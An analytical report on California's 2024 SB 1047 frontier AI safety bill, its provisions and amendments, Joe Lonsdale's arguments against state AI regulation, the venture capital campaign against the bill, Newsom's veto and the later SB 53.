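# Joe Lonsdale and California's SB 1047 AI safety bill

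## The bill and the record of Lonsdale's opposition

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Many of its opponents worked in venture capital. Joe Lonsdale, also a venture capitalist, publicly criticizes state AI regulation, but his view of this particular bill is harder to document.

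Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, in 2004. He is managing partner of 8VC, a venture capital firm that he co-founded in 2015 and moved from San Francisco to Austin, Texas, in 2020. In a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece about the move, he complained of Californian policies that "discourage business and innovation". He also founded and chairs the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank that advises state lawmakers and writes model bills for them, so he does not oppose state legislation as such. *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, a later essay on the 2025 proposal to override state AI laws, identifies him as an investor in many AI companies, so he has a financial stake in how governments regulate them.

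### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to the governor, placed duties on whoever trained a "covered model". Until 2027, a newly trained model counted as covered only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices on the day training began. The developer estimated this cost, counting only computing and not other spending such as salaries and data.

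The two tests would be equally strict at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, when 10^26 operations would cost $100 million. If cloud prices fell below that, the dollar test would become the stricter one. At 50 cents, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The Government Operations Agency, a state body, was to reset the computing threshold by 2027 and every year after that, but it had no power over the dollar figure, which would move only with inflation. Cheaper computing would therefore have let developers train steadily larger models outside the bill.

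A separate threshold applied to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model to adapt it to a task. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. A company that only built a product on another company's model did not become a developer. The original developer also had to guard against harm from "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned for more than $10 million without reaching the computing threshold. Read literally, the list leaves out a copy that was fine-tuned for less than $10 million and changed in no other way.

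SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered the same scale of death or damage from a model acting with little human supervision, if the conduct would be a serious enough crime had a person committed it, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's work had not materially contributed.

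Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced and sophisticated attackers, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the company would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The company had to put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, review it every year and publish it, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The state's Attorney General could ask for the full text.

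The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and of every derivative under the developer's control. Because of that limit, a company that released a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could then download and run, did not have to be able to switch off copies on other people's machines. It still had a duty to take care over what those copies might do.

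The bill required developers to assess, before using or releasing a model, whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. They also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers made that judgment themselves, without needing an official's advance approval, and could be held accountable for it later.

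The bill also required the developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release and every year after that. The developer had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. The bill defined an incident as any event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm through, for example, the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, or behaviour that no user had asked for.

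Under the bill's whistleblower section, a developer of a covered model could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punish them for it. Unlike the rest of the bill, this protection extended to reports about models below the thresholds, and it applied even if the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers had the same protection. The developer also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

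Much of this rested on the standard of "reasonable care", meaning roughly the care that a prudent developer would take. Falling short of it is what the law calls negligence. The bill named four things for a court to weigh:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

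None of the four was conclusive. A company with a good protocol could still lose in court, and no company could know in advance exactly how much testing would be enough. Guidance from the Government Operations Agency, due by 2027, might have reduced that uncertainty, but the bill would have applied to developers before then.

Only the Attorney General could sue to enforce the bill's safety duties. Employees who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction, but the bill gave members of the public no new right to sue. A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, could bring a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million.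 The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and could ask a court to order a developer to comply before any harm had occurred.

Besides developers and auditors, the bill regulated only operators of large computing clusters, defined as machines with a combined theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Operators had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and they had to be able to shut down those customers' workloads.

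Two clauses are relevant to the later argument over state and federal power. The bill did not apply where federal law pre-empted (overrode) it, and its safety duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The definition of a developer did not require a Californian address, so a company in Austin that trained a covered model and offered it to Californians would presumably have had the same duties as one in San Francisco.

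These provisions clearly make SB 1047 a regulation of development, because they placed duties on the people who build a model, whatever anyone later does with it. The alternative is to regulate use, which leaves developers free to build models and punishes or compensates for harmful acts that people commit with them.

### Amendments and passage

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. A California State Assembly committee analysis that June described the requirements as "not onerous", chiefly because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. The same analysis listed issues that Wiener had agreed to keep working on, including enforcement and the whistleblower protections.

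The bill changed most in August, when Wiener rewrote much of it in response to industry advice, according to Bustamante. Bustamante dates the amendments to 15 August, while LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the amended versions under 19 and 22 August. The earlier text would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with power to charge fees. Developers would have had to certify their compliance to the division under penalty of perjury, so an officer who knowingly signed a false certificate would have risked criminal prosecution. The amendments removed the division and replaced the sworn certificate with the signed statement to the Attorney General. They kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance.

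CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) summarizes successive versions of the bill and shows other changes made in the same round. The Labor Commissioner lost the power to bring civil actions under the bill. The earlier text banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause or enable critical harm. The new wording required an unreasonable risk that it "will" cause or "materially" enable such harm, which is harder for a prosecutor to show. The amendments also tightened one requirement by moving the start of annual audits from 2028 to 2026. Whether an objection applies therefore depends on which version it addressed. Complaints about perjury or a new regulatory division apply to the July text but not to the version Newsom vetoed.

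The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the result that day as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate approved the amended bill the next day, by 30 votes to 9 according to Bustamante, and the bill reached the governor on 9 September.

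In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure that put into law what the largest AI companies had already promised voluntarily. That description is fair for the bill's thresholds and its lack of a licence requirement, but less accurate for the legal position of covered developers, since a company that breaks a voluntary promise does not ordinarily face a penalty set as a share of its training costs.

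### Lonsdale's statements before the veto

Web searches found no statement by Lonsdale about SB 1047 from February to September 2024, either on his X account, JTLonsdale, or in a television interview, podcast or essay. This is far from proof that he made none, because web searches cover old X posts poorly and can easily miss a passing remark in a long podcast.

Lonsdale's nearest statements before and after that period are not evidence that he campaigned against the bill while legislators or Newsom could still act on what he said. His 2020 complaint about Californian policy came more than three years before the bill and concerned the state's business climate in general. His interview for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, is listed as covering regulation and the prospects for generative AI, but he recorded it on 12 December 2024, more than ten weeks after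 the veto.

Lonsdale's profession also reveals little about his view of SB 1047. An investor in AI start-ups had reasons to dislike the bill, but could object to its reasonable-care standard, its treatment of openly released models, or the idea of a state regulating AI at all. It is unknown which of these, if any, motivated Lonsdale in 2024. His case against this kind of law has to be inferred from his later writing, above all his essay on federal pre-emption, which criticizes state AI laws as a group.

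## Lonsdale's arguments tested against the bill

*Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups* appears in Lonsdale's *Sitemap* (2025), an index of that year's posts on his blog. Lonsdale wrote it to support a provision that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had put into the "Big Beautiful Bill", a large federal budget package. The provision would have denied certain federal broadband money to states that enforced their AI laws. The Senate was still preparing to vote on 25 June, when the Federation of American Scientists (2025), a science policy group, urged Congress to reject the provision. The essay therefore probably dates from around June 2025, about nine months after Newsom's veto.

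Lonsdale does not mention SB 1047 in it, so applying his arguments to the bill is an inference that he might not always accept. The same is true of his Fox News (2025) opinion piece from that February, which discussed bills in Texas, Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado. Those bills dealt with "algorithmic discrimination" and "high-risk" systems, which have little to do with mass-casualty weapons.

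### Start-ups and incumbents

Lonsdale writes that the largest technology companies are "thrilled" by a patchwork of state rules because only they can afford to comply. He says Amazon and Google will keep lawyers in dozens of states, but a medical start-up will not. He had already argued in the Fox News piece that "compliance drag" favours the giants even if a bill exempts certain start-ups.

Supporters of SB 1047 relied heavily on its exemption. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, an advocacy group, wrote in CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point* that for most start-ups and researchers the bill meant "business as usual". The *Guide to SB 1047* by thezvi, the pen name of commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, says more bluntly that below the thresholds the law does not apply at all, apart from some whistleblower protections, and that only a new law could change that. He is right about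 the dollar thresholds, which no agency could lower.

The table applies the bill's thresholds to three imaginary companies. Two are start-ups that spend $3 million and $12 million on computing to fine-tune an open model, and the third is a laboratory that trains a new model for $150 million. The table assumes that the open model is a covered model, because otherwise the fine-tuning rules would not apply. Each cell gives the number of operations the budget would buy and whether the company would have had a developer's duties before 2027.

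| Company | At $2 per 10^18 operations | At $1 | At $0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, $3 million | 1.5 × 10^24, no | 3 × 10^24, no | 7.5 × 10^24, no |
| Start-up, $12 million | 6 × 10^24, no | 1.2 × 10^25, no | 3 × 10^25, yes |
| Laboratory, $150 million | 7.5 × 10^25, no | 1.5 × 10^26, yes | 3.75 × 10^26, yes |

The $3 million start-up would have fallen outside the bill whatever the price of computing power, because it would not have reached the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. The whistleblower rules would have applied to it only if it worked as a contractor for a covered developer.

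The start-up that spends $12 million on fine-tuning would meet the bill's spending threshold but not its computing threshold if computing cost a dollar per 10^18 operations. At that price, a company would have to spend $30 million on fine-tuning before it took on any duties. The start-up would become a developer only once the price fell to 40 cents. Until then, its model would count as a derivative, and whoever trained the original would keep the duty of care over it.

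Lonsdale's argument is strongest for a new company that has just raised its first $150 million. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so such a company would have had the same duties as Google. Every $1.5 million a year it spent on lawyers, testers and auditors would have equaled 1 percent of a $150 million training bill, and it would have had few other products to spread the expense across. California lawmakers addressed this problem in a later AI safety bill. A California State Assembly committee proposed covering only developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. A later Assembly analysis describes lighter reporting duties for developers that make less than $500 million.

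The bill's standard of care could also have favoured incumbents, because a court would have compared a newcomer's protocol with those of rivals that had built similarly powerful models. The leading laboratories would have written most of those protocols, so their practices could have become the standard for other developers.

Still, compliance would rarely have been a newcomer's biggest obstacle. In his December 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, Lonsdale divided the AI business into five levels: chips, data centres, model companies, software infrastructure, and services that use AI. He advised against starting a new model company and said Elon Musk was the only person he would have backed to do it. His interviewer, Jon Hartley, attributed the large firms' lead to the fixed costs of building such models. Lonsdale was mostly building service companies, such as a healthcare billing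 business. SB 1047 would have placed no duties on such a company unless it trained or heavily fine-tuned a very large model.

His claim that big companies welcome such rules also fits this bill badly. Gandhi complained in CalMatters that Google and Meta were lobbying against it, and Lonsdale names Google as one of two likely winners from a patchwork of state laws. Google might still cope with fifty state laws better than its rivals could, even if it dislikes one strict law.

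The $3 million start-up was more exposed to an indirect effect of the bill, because it needed someone else to release an open model. Lonsdale does not raise this effect in the essay or the Fox News piece. He had a stake in the supply of open models. He told the Hoover Institution audience that his firm had invested in Ollama, which makes software that engineers use to run Meta's open Llama models.

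The bill's final version required a company that released a covered model's weights to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The company also had to take reasonable care over derivatives. These would have included the $3 million copy once the start-up combined it with other software, as it would in almost any product. An earlier version seems to have been broader. The law firm Foley summarized it as covering copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, and mentioned no minimum cost.

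The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability to a model's users. This would have protected the start-up from a licence that made it pay for the original developer's failings. But the developer would have lost one way to limit its own risk, and a cautious developer might have kept its weights private and sold access instead. The start-up would then have depended on a supplier that could become a competitor. Lonsdale described this danger in December 2024, without connecting it to regulation. He said model companies were trying to take over the software businesses built on them.

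The bill could plausibly have hurt small start-ups indirectly by discouraging releases. Nobody can measure how many, because it never took effect. Open models that cost less than $100 million to train would have remained available in any case.

By September 2026 Lonsdale was worried about different incumbents. At a Reuters event in Austin on the 25th, he criticized what he described as efforts by people at OpenAI and close to Anthropic to fund groups that campaign for stronger AI regulation. He said he did not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*). That month, the heads of both companies and Musk had called for leading developers to slow down. Lonsdale was responding to the politics of 2026, so his remarks are not evidence of who wanted SB 1047 two years earlier.

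He also said that he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic, and Brock describes the stake as small. It is unclear when he acquired it, though his remark in December 2024 that he would have backed only Musk suggests that he had no stake then. He remained on speaking terms with the company. A week after the Reuters event, he released a podcast episode called "Inside Anthropic", with regulatory capture among its advertised topics.

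### One state's law and fifty

In the essay, Lonsdale objects to "50 different systems regulating the math behind AI". He is making two complaints, one about the number of systems and one about regulating development at all. Only the second applies to a single state's bill.

The cost of complying with many state laws depends on how much they differ. Suppose one state's law costs a company $1 million a year. If the other 49 states copied it word for word and accepted the same documents, the total would stay close to $1 million. If each state required its own protocol, tests and auditor, the total could approach $50 million. If two states' rules contradicted each other, the company would have to give up one of the markets, however much it was willing to spend.

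SB 1047 would have required developers to consider guidance from two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute, which could have encouraged other states to adopt the same practices. But its duties would have applied in addition to those in other laws, so obeying another state's rules would not have excused a developer from California's.

If all fifty states had passed SB 1047, a medical start-up that spent $3 million on fine-tuning would still have had no duties under it. Lonsdale's example of a small company that cannot afford lawyers in dozens of states therefore works better against the bills he criticized in February 2025, which he said used vague terms and gave regulators wide discretion. Even against those bills, his argument is not entirely consistent. In the Fox News piece, he calls the four states' bills "near-identical" but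 also warns of a "Balkanized regulatory minefield". Complying with near-identical laws costs less than complying with differing ones, although separate courts and regulators could interpret the same words differently.

Lonsdale cites more than 1,000 state bills in a year to show the size of the problem, but that figure counts proposals, not laws. Adam Thierer, another critic of state regulation, gives the same total in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* and puts almost 50 of the proposals in California. Lonsdale does not say how many of the 1,000, like SB 1047, would have regulated AI development, only that "dozens" drew on European rules.

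His comparison to the early internet is stronger. He says Americans could not have tolerated an internet that was legal in South Dakota and unavailable in North Dakota. A company can block Californians from using a chatbot, but it cannot easily stop them from downloading a model it has released to everyone else. If an open model had posed an unreasonable risk under Californian law, its developer might have had to withhold it from the whole country, which would have given one state's judgment national effect even without a patchwork of state laws.

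Lonsdale answers that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. This supports Congress's power to override a law like SB 1047, which the bill itself accepted, but it does not show that California had to wait for Congress to act. Lonsdale presents the choice as one between a patchwork and "a coherent national standard", but the Cruz provision would not have created a standard, because it would only have stopped states from enforcing their laws. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the provision would endanger public trust in AI while the technology was changing quickly.

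In the Hoover Institution interview, Lonsdale praised the United States for having 50 states that could try different policies and learn from each other. Later in the same session, during a discussion of children and education, a woman told him she was helping to draft AI guidelines for Miami-Dade County. "You don't want to create any rules at all," he told her, though he allowed that a school could make rules for itself. One county's guidelines would not create 50 different sets of state rules, so he probably would have disliked SB 1047 even if no other state had copied it.

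### Liability for outcomes

Lonsdale accepts that states may punish people who do harm with AI and let victims sue. He wants states to keep their criminal and civil codes, and says the Cruz provision would generally have spared laws that are "outcome based". His example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which lets people sue over the misuse of their voices in AI-generated content. In the Fox News piece he points out that defamation, fraud and revenge porn are already illegal, and suggests updating criminal codes to deal with synthetic sexual images.

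Parts of SB 1047 resemble the law Lonsdale praises, notably the Attorney General's power to seek damages and the penalties for violations that caused harm. Reasonable care is also, as thezvi emphasizes, the default standard in common law, the rules that judges have built up through past cases. The bill was milder than the law Lonsdale praises in one respect, because it gave injured members of the public no new right to sue.

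Most of the bill's duties, however, applied whether or not anything went wrong. If two laboratories released equally dangerous models without proper tests and only one model caused a disaster, an outcome-based law would hold only that model's developer liable. Both would have broken the law under SB 1047, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to order either to comply.

Supporters wanted this because of the size of the harms. Gandhi wrote in CalMatters about bioweapons and crashed infrastructure, for which a lawsuit afterwards is a poor remedy. The threat of damages also gives a company little reason to prevent losses greater than its assets, because it cannot pay out more than it owns. The bill's property-damage threshold for critical harm was $500 million, more than three times the budget of the laboratory that spent $150 million on training. That laboratory's maximum penalty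 for a first violation would have been only $15 million. The drafters evidently expected some companies to try to limit what they could lose, so the bill required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to escape liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery.

Lonsdale's examples concern wrongs with an identifiable victim, and usually an identifiable culprit whom the victim can sue or the state can prosecute. He does not explain in either piece how civil and criminal law would deal with a mass-casualty attack that a model had made possible, and this is the largest gap in his case when applied to SB 1047.

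In the Fox News piece, Lonsdale argues against oversight in advance by citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem", the idea that no central authority can gather the scattered information it would need to manage a complex system. SB 1047 partly avoided this problem by letting each developer write its own protocol. But the state would still have issued rules for auditors, and a court could have decided later that a protocol was inadequate.

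Lonsdale adds that any new regulator would probably attract staff who want to expand government power. The governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four, including two academics. The bill barred members from having a financial interest in a company they regulated. This is a more mixed group than Lonsdale predicts, although he could reply that who appointed the members mattered more than their backgrounds.

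Lonsdale does not seem to object to audits in themselves. In an undated interview with Bair in *Why AI Doomers Have It All Wrong*, he calls AI "a potentially authoritarian technology in the wrong hands" and wants audits of the government's use of AI that officials cannot evade. He was talking about state power and did not propose the same checks for companies that build models.

### China, Europe and leaving California

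Lonsdale claims that European regulation has "all but killed the sector in Europe" and that Beijing would love to see "an AI mess" in the United States. He adds that his case would hold even without China, because Americans need AI's medical and economic benefits. He also warned Bair that it would be dangerous for other countries to get far ahead.

He offers no figures for Europe. The European Union's AI Act came into force only in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, probably after he wrote the essay. Older European rules, such as those on privacy, may have held companies back, but SB 1047 was not a privacy law and would have covered far fewer businesses.

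Lonsdale's argument about China is stronger. California could have fined an American laboratory much more easily than a Chinese one that put its model online, so American developers would have borne more of the cost of compliance. But the bill would also have required developers to protect their models from sophisticated and well-resourced attackers, a description that fits foreign intelligence services. Stealing a model would save a rival the expense of training its own. It is unknown whether American developers would have lost more from delays than they gained from better security, and Lonsdale does not discuss the trade-off.

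Some of the bill's critics made a narrower claim, that it would drive AI companies out of California. There is no record of Lonsdale saying this about SB 1047, though he had moved his own firm to Texas four years earlier. Gandhi dismissed the threat in CalMatters, arguing that start-ups have a much better chance of great success in Silicon Valley than anywhere else in the country.

Lonsdale's own experience partly supports Gandhi. He told the Hoover Institution audience that he first moved 60 percent of his firm to Austin, but the share fell to about half because some people had to go back to take part in what was happening in San Francisco. In *A Summer of AI in San Francisco*, he wrote that he was still spending "a lot of time" there in 2025 with founders at the frontier of AI. In the interview, he praised Texas mainly for physical construction. He said Tesla built its Austin factory in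 18 months and would have waited five or ten years for permits in California. A company that mostly needs researchers and rented computing has less to gain from quick building permits.

Moving out of California might not have freed a company from the bill, because the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on location. But the text did not expressly say that the duties applied to anyone doing business in California, so a court might have had to decide how far they reached. A laboratory that moved to Texas and served only Texans would have had a good argument that California had no authority over it, but it would have had to give up its Californian customers.

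## The venture capital campaign, the veto and what followed

Other venture capitalists fought SB 1047 by name while it was still before the legislature. The best-known firms were Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, which invests in very young start-ups and backed Airbnb and DoorDash.

### The investors' case

Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, set out the firm's objections in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview published on its website in June 2024, a month after the Senate passed the bill. He urged founders and engineers to call their Assembly members and complain on Twitter. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", meaning that people who misuse a model should be liable but its developer should not. He compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. But carmakers are liable for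 defects in the cars they sell, and the final bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee against misuse.

Midha also said developers would have to prove that nobody could possibly use their models for the dangerous purposes the bill listed. This was an exaggeration. The bill text a16z quoted six weeks later required only "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full certainty.

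His argument that more efficient algorithms would extend the computing threshold to many more models is flawed. He said developers would soon need far fewer operations to match a 10^26-operation model, but this would have the opposite effect, because they could build equally capable models without reaching the threshold. Falling computing prices would not have helped his case much, because of the $100 million test.

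Y Combinator, whose offices are in Wiener's district, published its letter on 21 June, according to the Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). More than 140 founders of AI start-ups signed it. They warned that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, they also argued that developers should not be liable for other people's misuse, that fixed thresholds would soon become arbitrary, and that the bill's vague terms would leave too much to judges. They called the shutdown requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". That complaint does not apply to the version Newsom vetoed, which did not require developers to switch off copies outside their control.

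Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July to dispute its public claims. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied by letter on 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The firm had more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers, so it had a large financial interest in the outcome.

The letter mainly concerned start-ups. Ramaswamy wrote that even early-stage AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training, citing as evidence several a16z companies that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill measured spending on computing for a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on that. His argument about fine-tuning was stronger, because the text at that time set no minimum cost for it. The final version added the $10 million minimum.

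Ramaswamy also warned that the number of covered models would grow quickly. He counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. But that was the threshold for fine-tuning, and the companies had trained these models from scratch, so the threshold for them was 10^26. His point about growth still holds. He cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate it would go from 3 × 10^25 operations to 10^26 in about ten months, though the $100 million test would still have applied.

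The August amendments resolved the letter's complaints about a new regulatory division and sworn certificates. Ramaswamy had predicted that companies, on their lawyers' advice, would list every imaginable risk in those certificates. Under the amended bill, a start-up could still lose access to the model it depended on if the Attorney General had that model shut down.

Martin Casado, another a16z partner, continued to object to developer liability after the veto. In *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, Brice (2024) reports that Casado called SB 1047 the worst of the many AI bills before American lawmakers for this reason. He said it departed from 30 to 40 years of software policy, though he allowed that this was "maybe" worth doing for AI. He also said that venture capitalists were biased and should not lead the debate, but that in this case he "was actually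 driving the conversation".

Commentators disagree about how new the liability would have been. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, agree with thezvi that reasonable care was already the legal standard. In their view, the bill mostly clarified that duty and let the state act against developers who refused to test their models. When Wiener made a similar claim, Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users usually block negligence suits over purely financial losses. That reply is weak for the harms the bill addressed, since people killed in an attack would have signed no contract with the developer.

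Trade groups joined the campaign. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August that the bill could "stifle innovation". It still opposed the bill after the amendments, and on 12 September it sent a second letter asking Newsom for a veto (NVCA, 2024). Eight organizations made a similar request in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. They complained, among other things, that legislators had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, to a feasibility study.

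### How Lonsdale compares

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic judged the amended version good on balance. Hetzner's *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (2024) reports that Musk wrote on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. The bill could have covered Musk's own AI company, xAI. Senior researchers also disagreed. Yann LeCun of Meta said that the bill would essentially kill open-source AI, while Geoffrey Hinton supported it.

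Lonsdale's connections are therefore a poor guide to his view in 2024. Musk, the one person he said he would have backed to start a model company, disagreed with a16z about the bill. The table compares what the two investment firms said in 2024 with what Lonsdale wrote in 2025.

| | Regulating use or development | State or federal rules | Known action on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Use only, with no liability for those who build models | Said the bill unlawfully burdened interstate commerce | Public campaign and letter to Wiener |
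| Y Combinator | Developers should not be liable for others' misuse | Warned that companies would leave California | Letter with more than 140 start-ups |
| Lonsdale | Use, through criminal and civil law | Wanted Congress to override state AI laws | None found |

Lonsdale's views are closest to a16z's on regulating how AI is used. Ramaswamy pointed out that federal law already makes bioweapons and large cyberattacks crimes, and Lonsdale made a similar argument about fraud and defamation. Midha's position is more extreme. Lonsdale wants states to keep their civil codes, and ordinary negligence law may let a victim sue a careless developer as well as the person who misused the model, whereas "zero liability" would rule out suing the developer.

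Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Lonsdale made different arguments about federal power. The firm relied on the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine under which courts can strike down a state law that burdens trade between states too heavily, even if Congress has done nothing. Lonsdale asked Congress to act, ending his essay with "Congress should take the lead". That would have been unnecessary if the courts were certain to strike such laws down, but they were not. In one of the cases a16z cited, pork producers lost a 2023 challenge to a Californian animal-welfare law.

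Like Lonsdale, Wiener was open to federal regulation. Hetzner reports that he told Bloomberg TV that Congress ought to handle the matter but had a "very poor record" on technology, so California should lead. The two men differ on whether a state should act while Congress does not.

There is no evidence that Lonsdale took part in the campaign. Ramaswamy alone signed a16z's letter, and neither 8VC nor the Cicero Institute was among the eight organizations in the R Street coalition. Web searches for Lonsdale or 8VC together with the bill found no letter with his signature. Such searches can miss names in long lists, so he could still have signed Y Combinator's letter or *Open Letter*, an online appeal for a veto. Even if 8VC belonged to the National Venture Capital Association, that would be weak evidence of his involvement, because the association represents hundreds of firms.

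### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the amount of computing that went into them. He thought that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill was open to this criticism because no agency could have lowered the $100 million threshold to cover a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous.

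He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection is less convincing for general-purpose models. A developer cannot know at release how people will use one, and a model that drafts emails for most users might help someone else plan a cyberattack.

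Newsom took the risks seriously and saw a role for states in addressing them. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A "California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it rested on evidence. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

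Newsom's reasoning partly resembles Lonsdale's later position, since both men prefer laws aimed at specific, known harms and worry about losing innovation. But meeting Newsom's main objection would mean covering small and cheap models, which would put duties on the start-ups that Lonsdale wants to protect. Newsom's interest in "high-risk" settings is also close to the approach of the state bills that Lonsdale attacked in February 2025. Lonsdale wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws even before it had written a national standard, whereas Newsom treated inaction by Congress as a reason for California to go ahead.

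It is difficult to tell how much the investors influenced the decision. Brice describes Casado's campaign as a "winning crusade", and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". Yet Newsom's veto message does not mention start-ups, open models or conflicting state laws, which were among the investors' central arguments, though he may have had reasons that he left out. Like Midha, he doubted that computing is a good measure of danger, but he feared that the threshold would miss some models, while Midha feared that it would catch too many.

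In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". He said that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, because nobody could enforce their voluntary promises. He said Newsom had contradicted himself by faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and complained that the governor's office had not raised these objections while there was time to amend the bill. He still welcomed Newsom's agreement that California had a role, and promised to work with the governor's new group of AI experts.

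Web searches found no reaction from Lonsdale to the veto between 29 September and the end of October 2024.

### Pre-emption, SB 53 and Leading the Future

The federal provision that Lonsdale supported in his 2025 essay failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it from the budget package. A second attempt to limit state AI laws failed later that year, and NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition. President Trump then issued an executive order that, according to ITPro, called for federal rules and criticized a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

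On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by Wiener. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not include SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual audits or general duty of reasonable care.

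SB 53 still uses 10^26 operations to determine which models it covers, so Newsom accepted a computing threshold after all, at least for duties lighter than SB 1047's. It requires less of developers with under $500 million in annual revenue, which addresses much of Lonsdale's argument about start-ups but not his objection to states regulating AI development.

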